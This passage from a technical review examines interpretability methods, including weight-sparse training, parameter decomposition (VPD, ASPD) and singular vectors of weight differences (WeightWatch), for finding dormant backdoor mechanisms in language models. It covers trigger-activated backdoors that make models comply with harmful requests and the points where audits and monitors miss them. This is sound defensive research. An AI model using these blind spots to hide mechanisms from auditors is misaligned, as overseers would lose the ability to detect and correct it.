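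Both methods also depend on data in a more basic way, because they take their features from SAEs and transcoders that other researchers trained on recorded activations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe WeightLens as removing the need for a dataset, which is true of the interpretation step but not of learning the dictionary of features. The coverage of the training data limits that dictionary, and interpreting it through the weights can't recover features it lacks. The approach is more useful for features that were rare in the dictionary's training data and are missing from the smaller dataset an analyst uses to label them.

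### Training networks to have few weights

Developers could try to prevent interference during training. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao argues that forcing most weights to zero is a straightforward way to ensure that a network has no interference weights. The neurons and residual stream coordinates then serve as the features, so researchers don't need a separate dictionary.

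Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code this way. After each training update, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They learned which units to keep and froze the others at their average activation over the pretraining data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with similar overall performance.

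One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quote. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand it without examples of the task. They think a circuit that counts nested brackets would be difficult to trace without such examples. Its main components have 283 connections, and other components left out of the explanation add 1,217 more.

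Still, understanding the bracket circuit let the researchers predict mistakes on unusual inputs. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close too many lists, and a very long list should dilute the signal and make it close too few. Both predictions were correct. An auditor wants this kind of generalization beyond the examined data, although the researchers started from a behavior they already knew.

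The circuits can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found circuits that worked differently from the original model. In one experiment, the prompts mentioned two people of opposite genders, and the model had to choose a pronoun for the first. Many of the extracted circuits relied on a shortcut that failed when both people had the same gender. The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases. The extraction had dropped a computation because the examples didn't require it, which is what would happen to a dormant mechanism. Drori usually set removed units to zero instead of their averages, and suggests that averages might have given more faithful circuits. (One reply to the post recommends choosing the removals adversarially, with limits to stop the adversary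 from exploiting random noise.)

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain one weight at a time, without choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, ran the model on a large collection of text and found the places where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places. For example, one weight mattered when the current token was "import" or "from".

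To test a function f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f applied and computed

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where f applies − original loss) / (loss with the weight removed everywhere − original loss)

A function f describes a weight well if keeping the weight only where f applies recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, and keeping it only where f does not apply recovers at most 25%. The function must also apply to no more than half of the text, which rules out descriptions that succeed by covering almost everything.

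On text that the language model hadn't seen, 35% of sampled nonzero weights passed in Gao and colleagues' sparse model and 17% in a sparse model from Drori, compared with 9% and 5% in two dense models. When weights had to pass reliably across ten separate samples of text, the rates fell to 15% and 9.6% for the sparse models and 1.5% and 0.4% for the dense ones. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the models. Sparse training makes individual weights easier to explain, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable explanation.

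A language model writes each of these explanations from examples in ordinary text, and the explanation is then tested on more text of the same kind. Removing a dormant weight would change no predictions on that text, so the language model would have no examples to describe. The denominator in the recovery formula would also be zero, leaving the score undefined. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that even an explanation that passes the test describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what it computes.

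Having almost no effect on ordinary text isn't enough to make a nonzero weight in a sparse model suspicious. Sparse models have so few nonzero weights that one with no effect might deserve a closer look from an auditor, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found nonzero weights in the sparse models whose removal changed the loss by less than a millionth of a nat.

Gao and colleagues also estimate that training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as training and running a dense model of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse training to produce frontier models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model to imitate an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. This training would do little to make the sparse model copy a mechanism that the training text never activates. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient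 Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead look for sparse structure in the weights of existing dense models.

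## Parameter decomposition

An SAE fitted to ordinary activations can miss a dormant mechanism. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, so the mechanism must be somewhere in those pieces. But the method uses data to decide how to divide the weights, and data that never activate a mechanism give no information about which pieces belong to it.

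### From APD to VPD

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that a single vector implements this fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs that use the fact, while removing the vector should make no difference on any other input.

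APD looks for components that are faithful, simple and minimal. Components are faithful if they add up to the network's weights, simple if each involves few layers and few directions, and minimal if the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. Braun and colleagues define minimality over the training distribution, so the definition of a component depends on data, as does the procedure for finding one.

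For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters. It then runs the network on the sum of the k highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors. But each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and gradients poorly predict the effect of removing a component. The results also depended heavily on k, and the right value for a real model isn't known in advance.

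*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems with a second version, SPD. It splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces, learns to predict which pieces matter on each input, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces. SPD worked on all of APD's toy networks and on harder ones that APD could barely handle.

Removing pieces at random was too weak a test for language models, because a random draw rarely hits the worst combination. SPD-style training produced decompositions in which removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces could make the output worse than random guessing. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the most damaging combination. The resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was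 the first version to decompose a full language model.

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ

Each uᵢvᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. Given an activation x, it produces uᵢ(vᵢ·x), so it measures how much of the direction vᵢ is in x and outputs that amount along uᵢ. The remainder Δ is W minus the sum of the subcomponents, so the equation holds exactly. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so VPD can give separate subcomponents to features in superposition. Singular value decomposition also produces rank-one pieces, but no more than the rank of the matrix, and it does not account for what later layers do with the output.

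The causal importance function gives each subcomponent i a number qᵢ(t) between 0 and 1 at each token position t. A value of 1 means the model needs the whole subcomponent at that position. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. Δ always has a causal importance of 0, by definition.

The causal importance function is itself a transformer that takes the activations entering every weight matrix and predicts all the importances together. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters in the main experiment, eight times as many as the model it helps decompose.

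VPD tests the predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask:

mᵢ = qᵢ + (1 − qᵢ) rᵢ

Here rᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1. If a subcomponent's importance is 1, its mask is 1 whatever rᵢ is. If its importance is 0, its mask equals rᵢ, so the subcomponent can be anywhere from fully absent to fully present. Δ has its own mask. The masked pieces add up to a new weight matrix for each position, which the model uses in place of W.

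VPD requires the output to stay the same under every combination of masks, which is stricter than requiring it to stay the same when all the unimportant subcomponents are removed together. For example, two subcomponents might push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would change it, so VPD has to count both as important.

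The strict rule also excludes lookup tables. Someone could invent one component for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, and declare every other component unimportant for that text. These components would not reflect how the model works, but they would pass a test that removed all the others together. They fail when the masks restore some of the others.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of five losses. The first two use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

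1. Random reconstruction: the average KL divergence between the original model's output and the masked model's output, with every rᵢ drawn at random.
2. Adversarial reconstruction: the same average, with the rᵢ chosen by the adversary to make it as large as possible.
3. Importance: the average over positions t of Σᵢ qᵢ(t)ᵖ.
4. Frequency: the average over positions t of Σᵢ qᵢ(t)ᵖ log₂(1 + Σₛ qᵢ(s)ᵖ), where s runs over all positions in the batch.
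5. Remainder: (1/N) Σ (entries of Δ)², where N is the number of weights that VPD decomposes.

The weights on these losses are 0.5, 0.5, 0.0002, 0.0001 and 10 million. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the importance loss closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

The frequency loss separates unrelated computations that fit into one rank-one matrix. Suppose a subcomponent is fully important at 1,000 positions in a batch, half for one computation and half for another. Before averaging, it adds 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970, to the frequency loss. Two subcomponents, each fully important at 500 of those positions, would add only about 8,970. The importance loss is the same either way, so only the frequency loss favors the split.

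Bushnaq and colleagues limit the adversary. In a model with many features in superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise to the output, and normally the noise mostly cancels. An unrestricted adversary could remove every circuit whose noise is negative and keep those whose noise is positive, which would ruin the output even if the decomposition were correct. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same rᵢ for all the texts in a batch. During training, to save compute, they carry the adversary's choices over from one batch to the next and update them three times per step.

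### Decomposing a small language model

The model in the main experiment has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, leaving out the embeddings. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens from the same dataset, a quarter as many as the original training.

The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still "alive" at the end, meaning that their average causal importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 of the alive subcomponents (2.1%) had nonzero causal importance at any one position.

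Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much of the model these subcomponents capture by running it without Δ under several kinds of masks. They compared its loss on new text with the original model's loss earlier in training. "Compute recovered" is the share of training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in the model | Loss (nats) | Compute recovered |
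|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the subcomponents are nearly equivalent to the original weights. The few that VPD marks as important at each position perform much worse, matching a model about a tenth of the way through training. Loss falls slowly late in training, so comparing models by the percentage of training completed makes modest differences in loss look large. Still, an auditor who read only the important subcomponents would be studying a noticeably weaker model.

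The adversarial test went worse. The adversary found masks that moved the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 optimization steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability could not score above 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think they could make the decomposition much more robust, but they don't know how robust it should be, since some of the damage may come from the noise of inactive circuits.

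### Where a dormant mechanism goes

The following is a derivation from the five losses, not an experimental result. It uses the toy network with g = 5 and h = 3, so W = diag(2, 1, 5, 3). Ordinary inputs have x₃ = x₄ = 0.

On an ordinary input, a subcomponent uᵢvᵢᵀ contributes uᵢ(vᵢ₁x₁ + vᵢ₂x₂). The third and fourth entries of vᵢ have no effect on this contribution, whatever the masks are, so they don't affect either reconstruction loss. The causal importance function takes only the activations as input, so the importance and frequency losses don't depend on those entries either. Only the remainder loss depends on them, because it compares the subcomponents with every entry of W.

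Here are four ways to divide the network. The notation x₃ → 5y₃ stands for a piece that adds five times the third input to the third output, before the ReLU.

| Division | Pieces used on ordinary inputs | Subcomponents never used | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left over | x₁ → 2y₁ and x₂ → y₂ | None | x₃ → 5y₃ and x₄ → 3y₄ |
| Separate | x₁ → 2y₁ and x₂ → y₂ | x₃ → 5y₃ and x₄ → 3y₄ | 0 |
| Mixed | x₁ → 2y₁ and x₂ → y₂ | 2.5x₃ + 1.5x₄ → y₃ + y₄ and 2.5x₃ − 1.5x₄ → y₃ − y₄ | 0 |
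| Entangled | x₁ + x₃ → 2y₁ and x₂ → y₂ | x₃ → 5y₃ − 2y₁ and x₄ → 3y₄ | 0 |

The pieces in each row add up to the same W, so the dormant mechanisms are never lost. If x₃ = 1 and the other inputs are 0, the pieces in every row produce an output of 5 in the third coordinate. Four of the five losses are also identical in every row. The remainder loss is (25 + 9)/16, or about 2.1, in the first row and zero in the others. It pushes g and h out of Δ and into subcomponents, but does not favor any one of the last three rows.

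An auditor wants the "separate" division. In the "mixed" division, both unused subcomponents respond to both triggers and write to both outputs, so they look like two versions of one mechanism. In the "entangled" division, even the explanation of ordinary behavior is wrong, because the subcomponent that handles x₁ also appears to respond to x₃. An unused subcomponent cancels that response, but someone studying only the used subcomponents would miss the cancellation.

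Before the main training, VPD fits the subcomponents to the weights for 400 steps using only the remainder loss. The main training then adds no other information about dormant weights, so how VPD divides them into subcomponents would depend largely on the random starting values.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, found much the same result in a small trained network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. They ran SPD with only one input ever active, so the other four were always inactive, like x₃ and x₄. The subcomponents correctly described how the network handled the active input, but had arbitrary weights for the rest. Many subcomponents that were never important had nonzero weights for every input except the active one.

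VPD's adversary doesn't help, because it chooses which pieces to remove but not the inputs. An unused piece contributes zero on ordinary inputs, so multiplying its contribution by a mask changes nothing. An adversary that also chose inputs could expose the piece by setting x₃ = 1, but it would then be searching for triggers, which is the original problem.

If ordinary inputs partly activate a mechanism, the adversary can expose some bad decompositions of it. In the earlier example of 5·ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1), a neuron computes the ReLU and a later weight supplies the 5. Suppose ordinary inputs sometimes have x₃ = 1 or x₄ = 1 but never both. A decomposition could split the neuron's weight of 1 on x₃ into pieces of 3 and −2. If the adversary removed the −2, the neuron would output 2 instead of 0 on an input with x₃ = 1, which would damage the reconstruction. VPD would therefore avoid this split.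 But the losses still don't favor putting the weights on x₃ and x₄ in separate subcomponents over putting them in the same one. The later weight of 5 always receives an input of zero, so it is as unconstrained as g.

Since one mechanism can span several matrices, VPD also has an optional step that groups subcomponents into full components. It minimizes a description length, which for k groups is

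Σⱼ sⱼ (log₂ k + α · rankⱼ)

where sⱼ is the number of positions at which group j is important and α is an adjustable constant. For two groups that are never important, both values of s are zero. Merging them reduces k and adds no cost, so it always lowers the total. If the step included unused subcomponents, it would put all of them in one group, and g and h would end up together even if training had separated them.

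Parameter decomposition should capture rare mechanisms better than an SAE does. Marking one subcomponent as important at a single position in a batch adds about 0.0003 to the loss, before averaging over positions. Leaving it out adds an amount roughly equal to how much its absence changes the output there. Both amounts shrink in the same proportion as the mechanism becomes rarer, and thousands of subcomponents are available to represent it. But if the model needed a subcomponent at only one position in two million, its average importance would fall below the cutoff for counting as alive, even though 13 billion tokens contain about 6,500 such positions. An auditor should therefore examine the "dead" subcomponents before discarding them.

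### The case for staying in the network's own form

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition assumes less about a network than activation-based methods do. A transcoder replaces a layer with a wider one that often has a different nonlinearity. It can perform computations that the original layer could not, so it may match the layer's outputs on the training text by computing them differently. But any combination of parameter components is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. They also say that the difference in form between a transcoder and the layer it replaces makes it hard to predict how the model's algorithm will behave on data unlike the data used to study it. If so, researchers might be able to use parameter components to better predict the model's behavior on new inputs.

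The direct comparison with transcoders doesn't test this, because it varied how the replacements were trained and scored but not the kind of text. When each method was trained on its usual objective, VPD lost less of the model's performance for a given number of active pieces. Most of that advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective, although VPD did better than transcoders on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

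Editing experiments come closer, because they require a prediction about weights the model has never had. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that matters after the eyes of an emoticon, such as a colon. They added the output direction for the letter "o" to what it writes, and the model completed emoticons with "o" more often. For comparison, they trained small add-on matrices to make the same change. With 10 training examples, the add-ons disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947, they disturbed both less. The researchers chose emoticons because few subcomponents seemed to be involved.

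The derivation above suggests that a good decomposition could well predict what the model will do on an input that combines familiar directions in a new way. For an input along a direction absent from the data, the full sum gives the right answer, but so does the original model. The individual pieces may be misleading there. In the "entangled" division, for example, the piece for x₁ wrongly predicts that x₃ will affect the first output.

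A decomposition that preserves dormant weights can still be useful once another method has suggested a trigger. An auditor could run the model on that trigger and compute ‖uᵢ‖(vᵢ·x) for every subcomponent, including those that had never mattered on earlier inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues use this quantity as a second measure of activity, alongside causal importance. In the toy network, this would lead the auditor to the weights that respond to x₃, even in the "mixed" division.

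### Unexplained weight as a warning

An auditor might hope to notice that some of the weights have no apparent use, even if VPD can't describe a dormant mechanism. In the main experiment, 28,940 of the 38,912 subcomponents were dead. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately provide more subcomponents than necessary, so the count of dead ones alone means little. A better measure would be how much weight the dead subcomponents and Δ contain.

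The final remainder loss was 0.0000024, which corresponds to a sum of squared entries of about 68 across 28 million weights. Δ could easily include a rank-one piece with a squared norm of 1, although training would discourage this, because leaving such a piece in Δ adds about 0.35 to the total loss, more than half as much as the other four losses combined. Removing Δ raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.01 nats, but this would be true whether Δ contained noise or a backdoor.

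A clean model would also have unexplained weight, because random initial values can survive in directions that training never uses and some of the weights are interference. The auditor would therefore have to decompose clean models for comparison.

Unexplained change in the weights would be a better warning. In the toy network, fine-tuning can raise h from 0 to 3 only if some of the fine-tuning data have a nonzero x₄. If ΔW contains a large piece that none of the auditor's data use, the fine-tuning data probably included something the auditor doesn't have. In a real model, fine-tuning has side effects, so some unexplained change would be harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to a weight difference as future work.

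For the same reason, developers are better placed than outside auditors. A developer who decomposes a model on its full training data has, in principle, every input that helped build a planted backdoor. Bushnaq and colleagues did this, using the same dataset for training and decomposition. But a disposition that nobody planted might first appear in situations unlike any in training, so even the full training data might not activate it.

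Parameter decomposition could also be used to raise an alarm while the model is in use. Braun and colleagues hoped it would help with mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs produced by unusual mechanisms. A monitor could compare the full model's output with that of a reduced model containing only the pieces used on ordinary inputs. In the first three divisions of the toy network, the trigger x₃ = 1 would make the full network output 5 in the third coordinate and the reduced network output 0. The warning would come only when the trigger arrived, as with an SAE's reconstruction error. It would also be unreliable with the current decomposition, because keeping only the important subcomponents already raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.23 nats.

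### Targeted decomposition

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only what it uses on chosen inputs. Their method takes target data, which the researcher wants to explain, and general text. On target data, the adversary can remove any amount of Δ, so the subcomponents must reproduce the output without it. On general text, Δ stays fully in place. The importance loss never includes Δ, so anything not needed on the target data moves into Δ.

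They tested this on the model from the VPD experiment, with CSS (web-page style sheets) as the target. The run used about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model containing only these had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. In those languages, it often defaulted to a single word, such as "the" in English.

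Another experiment used a 12-layer model and two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". These completions resemble a harmless backdoor because a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased its completion and left almost all other text unaffected. Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", even inside longer ordinary code.

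The CSS run used at most about 3.3 billion tokens across both streams, compared with 13 billion for VPD. In that sense the method needs less data, but someone must also choose the target, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger can't include it. The mechanism would go into Δ with everything else that the target data don't use. For a CSS target, that includes most of the model's knowledge of English and Python, so a large Δ would be no warning at all. (In the CSS run, a penalty also shrank dead subcomponents toward zero, which would move any dormant weights they contained into Δ.)

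The method looks more useful after a search has found a trigger. An auditor could then use triggered prompts as the target and remove the resulting subcomponents, but backup mechanisms could survive the removal. To test for this, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number through either of two attention layers, each sufficient on its own. The decomposition often kept one mechanism and left an equivalent one in Δ. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS experiment, but not in the Python experiment.

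### Activation-grounded decomposition

A method from September 2026, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), relies more heavily on activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* starts from the observation that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone do not determine which pieces the model uses. ASPD settles the matter by learning a dictionary of activation features together with the weight components. Each component has its own feature, and it is on when that feature is active and off otherwise. Training minimizes the average over text of

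‖Wx − Σᵢ sᵢuᵢ(vᵢ·x)‖² + ‖a − â‖²

where sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 if it isn't, a is an activation from the residual stream, and â is the dictionary's reconstruction of it. The first term compares outputs at the matrix itself, whereas VPD's reconstruction losses compare them at the end of the model.

To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For one matrix in Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 62% with ASPD and 20% with VPD. For one in Qwen-3-8B, it was 57% with ASPD and 22% with VPD. These results suggest that VPD doesn't yet work well on larger models. But Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD usually needs extensive tuning for each new model, so the comparison may understate how well VPD can work.

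Each ASPD run, including one that decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small together, used 2 billion tokens. That is less data than VPD used, but the result depends more on the data, because every term in the loss comes from recorded activations and the components don't have to add up to W. On the toy network's ordinary inputs, Wx is always (2x₁, x₂, 0, 0), so the loss would be the same for any values of g and h. ASPD therefore has the same data-coverage limit as an SAE.

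The researchers tested a loss that trains the components to add up to the weights. When they added it to a simpler variant of ASPD, the variant's success rate in the odd-one-out test fell from 60% to 36% on Qwen-3-8B and from 29% to 24% on Gemma-2-2B. The effects on VPD were mixed. They left this loss out of ASPD, which makes sense for explaining what a model does on ordinary text, but the loss is the only part of VPD's training that preserves a fully dormant mechanism.

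## Singular vectors of weights and of weight changes

VPD learns how to divide a matrix from billions of tokens of text. The singular value decomposition (SVD) divides a matrix using only the numbers in it, so the choice of inputs can't bias the result. It writes a matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The input directions vᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions uᵢ. The singular values σᵢ are zero or positive and come in decreasing order. For an input x,

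Wx = Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ

Each piece takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result in the direction uᵢ. The pieces add up to W, so together they include any part of a dormant mechanism that W holds, but the auditor still has to work out which pieces to look at.

### What the ranking measures

The toy network's matrix is diag(2, 1, g, h). With h = 0, the position of the dormant direction x₃ depends entirely on the size of g:

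| g | Singular values | Input directions, in the same order | Rank of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 2, 1, 0 | x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄ | First |
| 0.1 | 2, 1, 0.1, 0 | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Third, above only a direction that does nothing |
| 1 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | x₁, two mixtures of x₂ and x₃, x₄ | Undefined |

In the last row, W scales x₂ and x₃ equally, so the SVD is not unique. One valid choice gives x₂ and x₃ separate singular vectors. Another uses the directions (x₂ + x₃)/√2 and (x₂ − x₃)/√2, each of which mixes an ordinary input with a dormant one. Exactly equal singular values are rare in trained matrices, but nearly equal ones cause a similar problem. If W also added 0.001x₂ to the third output and 0.001x₃ to the second, the mixed directions would be the only valid choice, with singular values of 1.001 and 0.999.

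The ranking also depends on how the matrix's inputs are scaled. Suppose an earlier layer supplies x₃. If that layer's output were ten times larger and g were 0.5 instead of 5, the network would compute the same function, but x₃ would fall from first place to third. A singular value measures gain, which is how much the matrix magnifies a direction. It doesn't measure how often inputs contain that direction or what later layers do with the result.

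Singular vectors must also be perpendicular to each other, even though the directions that mechanisms use need not be. For example, two backdoors might have trigger directions 45 degrees apart, each with a gain of 5 and each writing to its own output. The first singular vector would then lie halfway between the two triggers, with a singular value of about 6.5. The second would be perpendicular to the first, with a value of about 2.7, so neither would match a trigger.

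An auditor can't save effort by ignoring the smallest singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) examines matrices from BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. The singular values of a random matrix follow a known distribution, so departures from it are a sign of learning. The paper finds departures among both the smallest and the largest singular values. It also reports that the corresponding singular vectors overlap considerably with the main directions of the model's activations. This overlap helps explain ordinary behavior, but a dormant direction would have no counterpart in the activations that ordinary inputs produce.

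### Reading directions as tokens

A singular vector is a list of thousands of numbers that a person can't interpret directly. One way to interpret it without running the model is to translate it into tokens, as WeightLens does with dictionary features. The model's final matrix shows which tokens an output direction promotes, and the token embeddings suggest what an input direction responds to.

Elhage and colleagues had read the weights of a small attention-only model this way in 2021. Over the next two years, other researchers extended the approach to the output vectors of MLP layers, then to whole matrices and their singular vectors. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial for interpretability researchers, describes the singular vectors of transformer weights as highly interpretable and the leading ones as aligned with meaningful directions in the residual stream.

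The first direction may be an exception. Brown had tried a similar analysis on image models and found the first direction systematically less interpretable than the rest. In one network it tended to encode a fur or hair texture that many classes share. That makes sense if the ranking measures gain, since a network might well amplify something it uses for many purposes.

More recent work uses singular vectors as parts of larger explanations. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits attention heads and MLPs into singular directions and finds separate computations within a single head. It validates them on standard tasks such as indirect object identification, where the model must identify which of two people receives something. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) decomposes MLP matrices directly instead of training sparse autoencoders or transcoders.

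Vocabulary reading works well for directions close to the model's input or output. It is less promising in the middle of a model, where the Gaperon trigger's signal takes a form that even classifiers trained to recognize French misclassify as English. It also gives the auditor thousands of token lists and no reason to suspect any particular one.

### Why subtracting a base model helps

Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights leaves fewer singular vectors to inspect. Suppose the toy network's base matrix is diag(2, 1, 0, 0), and fine-tuning raises g, the third diagonal entry, from 0 to 0.1. The x₃ direction has the third-largest singular value in the fine-tuned matrix and the only nonzero one in the weight difference, ΔW = diag(0, 0, 0.1, 0).

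Zhong and Raghunathan give an idealized reason to expect fine-tuned behaviors among the top singular vectors. Suppose gradient descent trains a matrix on a single activation v for T steps. At each step, let dₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, and let η be the learning rate. The total change is

ΔW = −η(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T)vᵀ

Training a weight matrix on a single activation v changes it by a rank-one matrix, whose input direction is v and whose output direction is the accumulated correction. Real fine-tuning uses many examples, and v drifts as earlier layers change. But poisoned examples all contain the trigger, so the parts of their updates that depend on it should point in similar directions and add up.

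### How WeightWatch works

WeightWatch turns this idea into a monitor for a fine-tuned language model:

1. In each layer, it subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for two matrices: the one that writes the attention layer's result to the residual stream and the one that writes the MLP's result.
2. It computes the SVD of each difference and keeps the first 20 output directions, which makes 40 per layer.
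3. It runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary chats. After each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between every token's activation and each of that layer's directions, and records the lowest and highest values. User and assistant tokens have separate ranges.
4. It flags a new input if any token falls outside any range by more than 0.01, then widens the range to include the new value.

The monitor skips the last three layers for numerical stability, so a 32-layer model such as Llama-2 7B has 29 × 40 = 1,160 monitored directions.

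The output directions uᵢ describe what the changed matrix writes. A trigger would match the input directions vᵢ, which WeightWatch doesn't use, so the method monitors for the trigger's effect inside the model and doesn't reconstruct the trigger itself.

In the toy network with g = 5 planted by fine-tuning, the first output direction is the third coordinate. Ordinary outputs have a cosine similarity of 0 with it, so the normal range is just 0. The input (3, 1, 1, 0) produces the output (6, 1, 5, 0), whose similarity is 5/√62, or about 0.63, so the monitor flags it. With g = 0.1, the similarity would be about 0.016, barely outside the margin. In a real model, ordinary activations have some component along almost every direction, so a faint signal could easily stay within the normal range.

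The monitor's false positive rate has a simple bound. Suppose it has seen n − 1 ordinary chats and receives another from the same source. For any one direction, each of the n chats is equally likely to have produced the lowest value, so the new one sets a record low with probability 1/n. The same holds for a record high. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most

2t/n

Zhong and Raghunathan set the ranges from 45,000 chats when they measured false positives on their backdoored models. With 1,160 directions, the bound on the false positive rate is about 5%, or 10% counting the user and assistant ranges separately. The measured rates were below 1%, perhaps because a chat that is unusual along one direction is often unusual along others too. The bound assumes that future chats resemble past ones, and it does not limit how many triggers the monitor misses.

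### Detection results

The backdoored models in the main experiment were all versions of Llama-2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Some were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts ΔW to a few directions, and others with full fine-tuning or poisoned reinforcement learning. Zhong and Raghunathan measured how often WeightWatch had flagged a triggered prompt before the model began its answer, and how often by the end.

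| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
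| Full | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan report 93–100% detection across nine setups, but only eight fall in that range. They attribute the weak result in the third row to two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the ordinary chats and so widen the normal ranges. When they repeated the attack with rarer words, detection rose to 53% before the answer but only to 70% by the end, so common words seem to explain only part of the weak result.

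The results for full fine-tuning also depend on how the researchers built the backdoors. An earlier version of the work used a poorer training dataset, which made the models incoherent. On those models, WeightWatch flagged 99% of answers for the single word, 56% for the two words together and 73% for either of two words. The current figures come from more coherent models trained on new data. An auditor can't control which kind of model an attacker releases.

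Two comparisons suggest that WeightWatch's results depend largely on the singular directions themselves. On the five models with poisoned reinforcement learning, WeightWatch flagged 98.7–100% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate below 2%. BEAT, which uses only the model's answers, caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false positive rate of 2%. Another method, unlike BEAT, used the base model, but it measured only the total size of the difference between the two models' activations. It caught 97% of triggered prompts on one model and 12% on another. These models had also received safety training, which changes activations on harmful requests with or without a trigger, so the total size doesn't separate the effect of the trigger from that of safety training.

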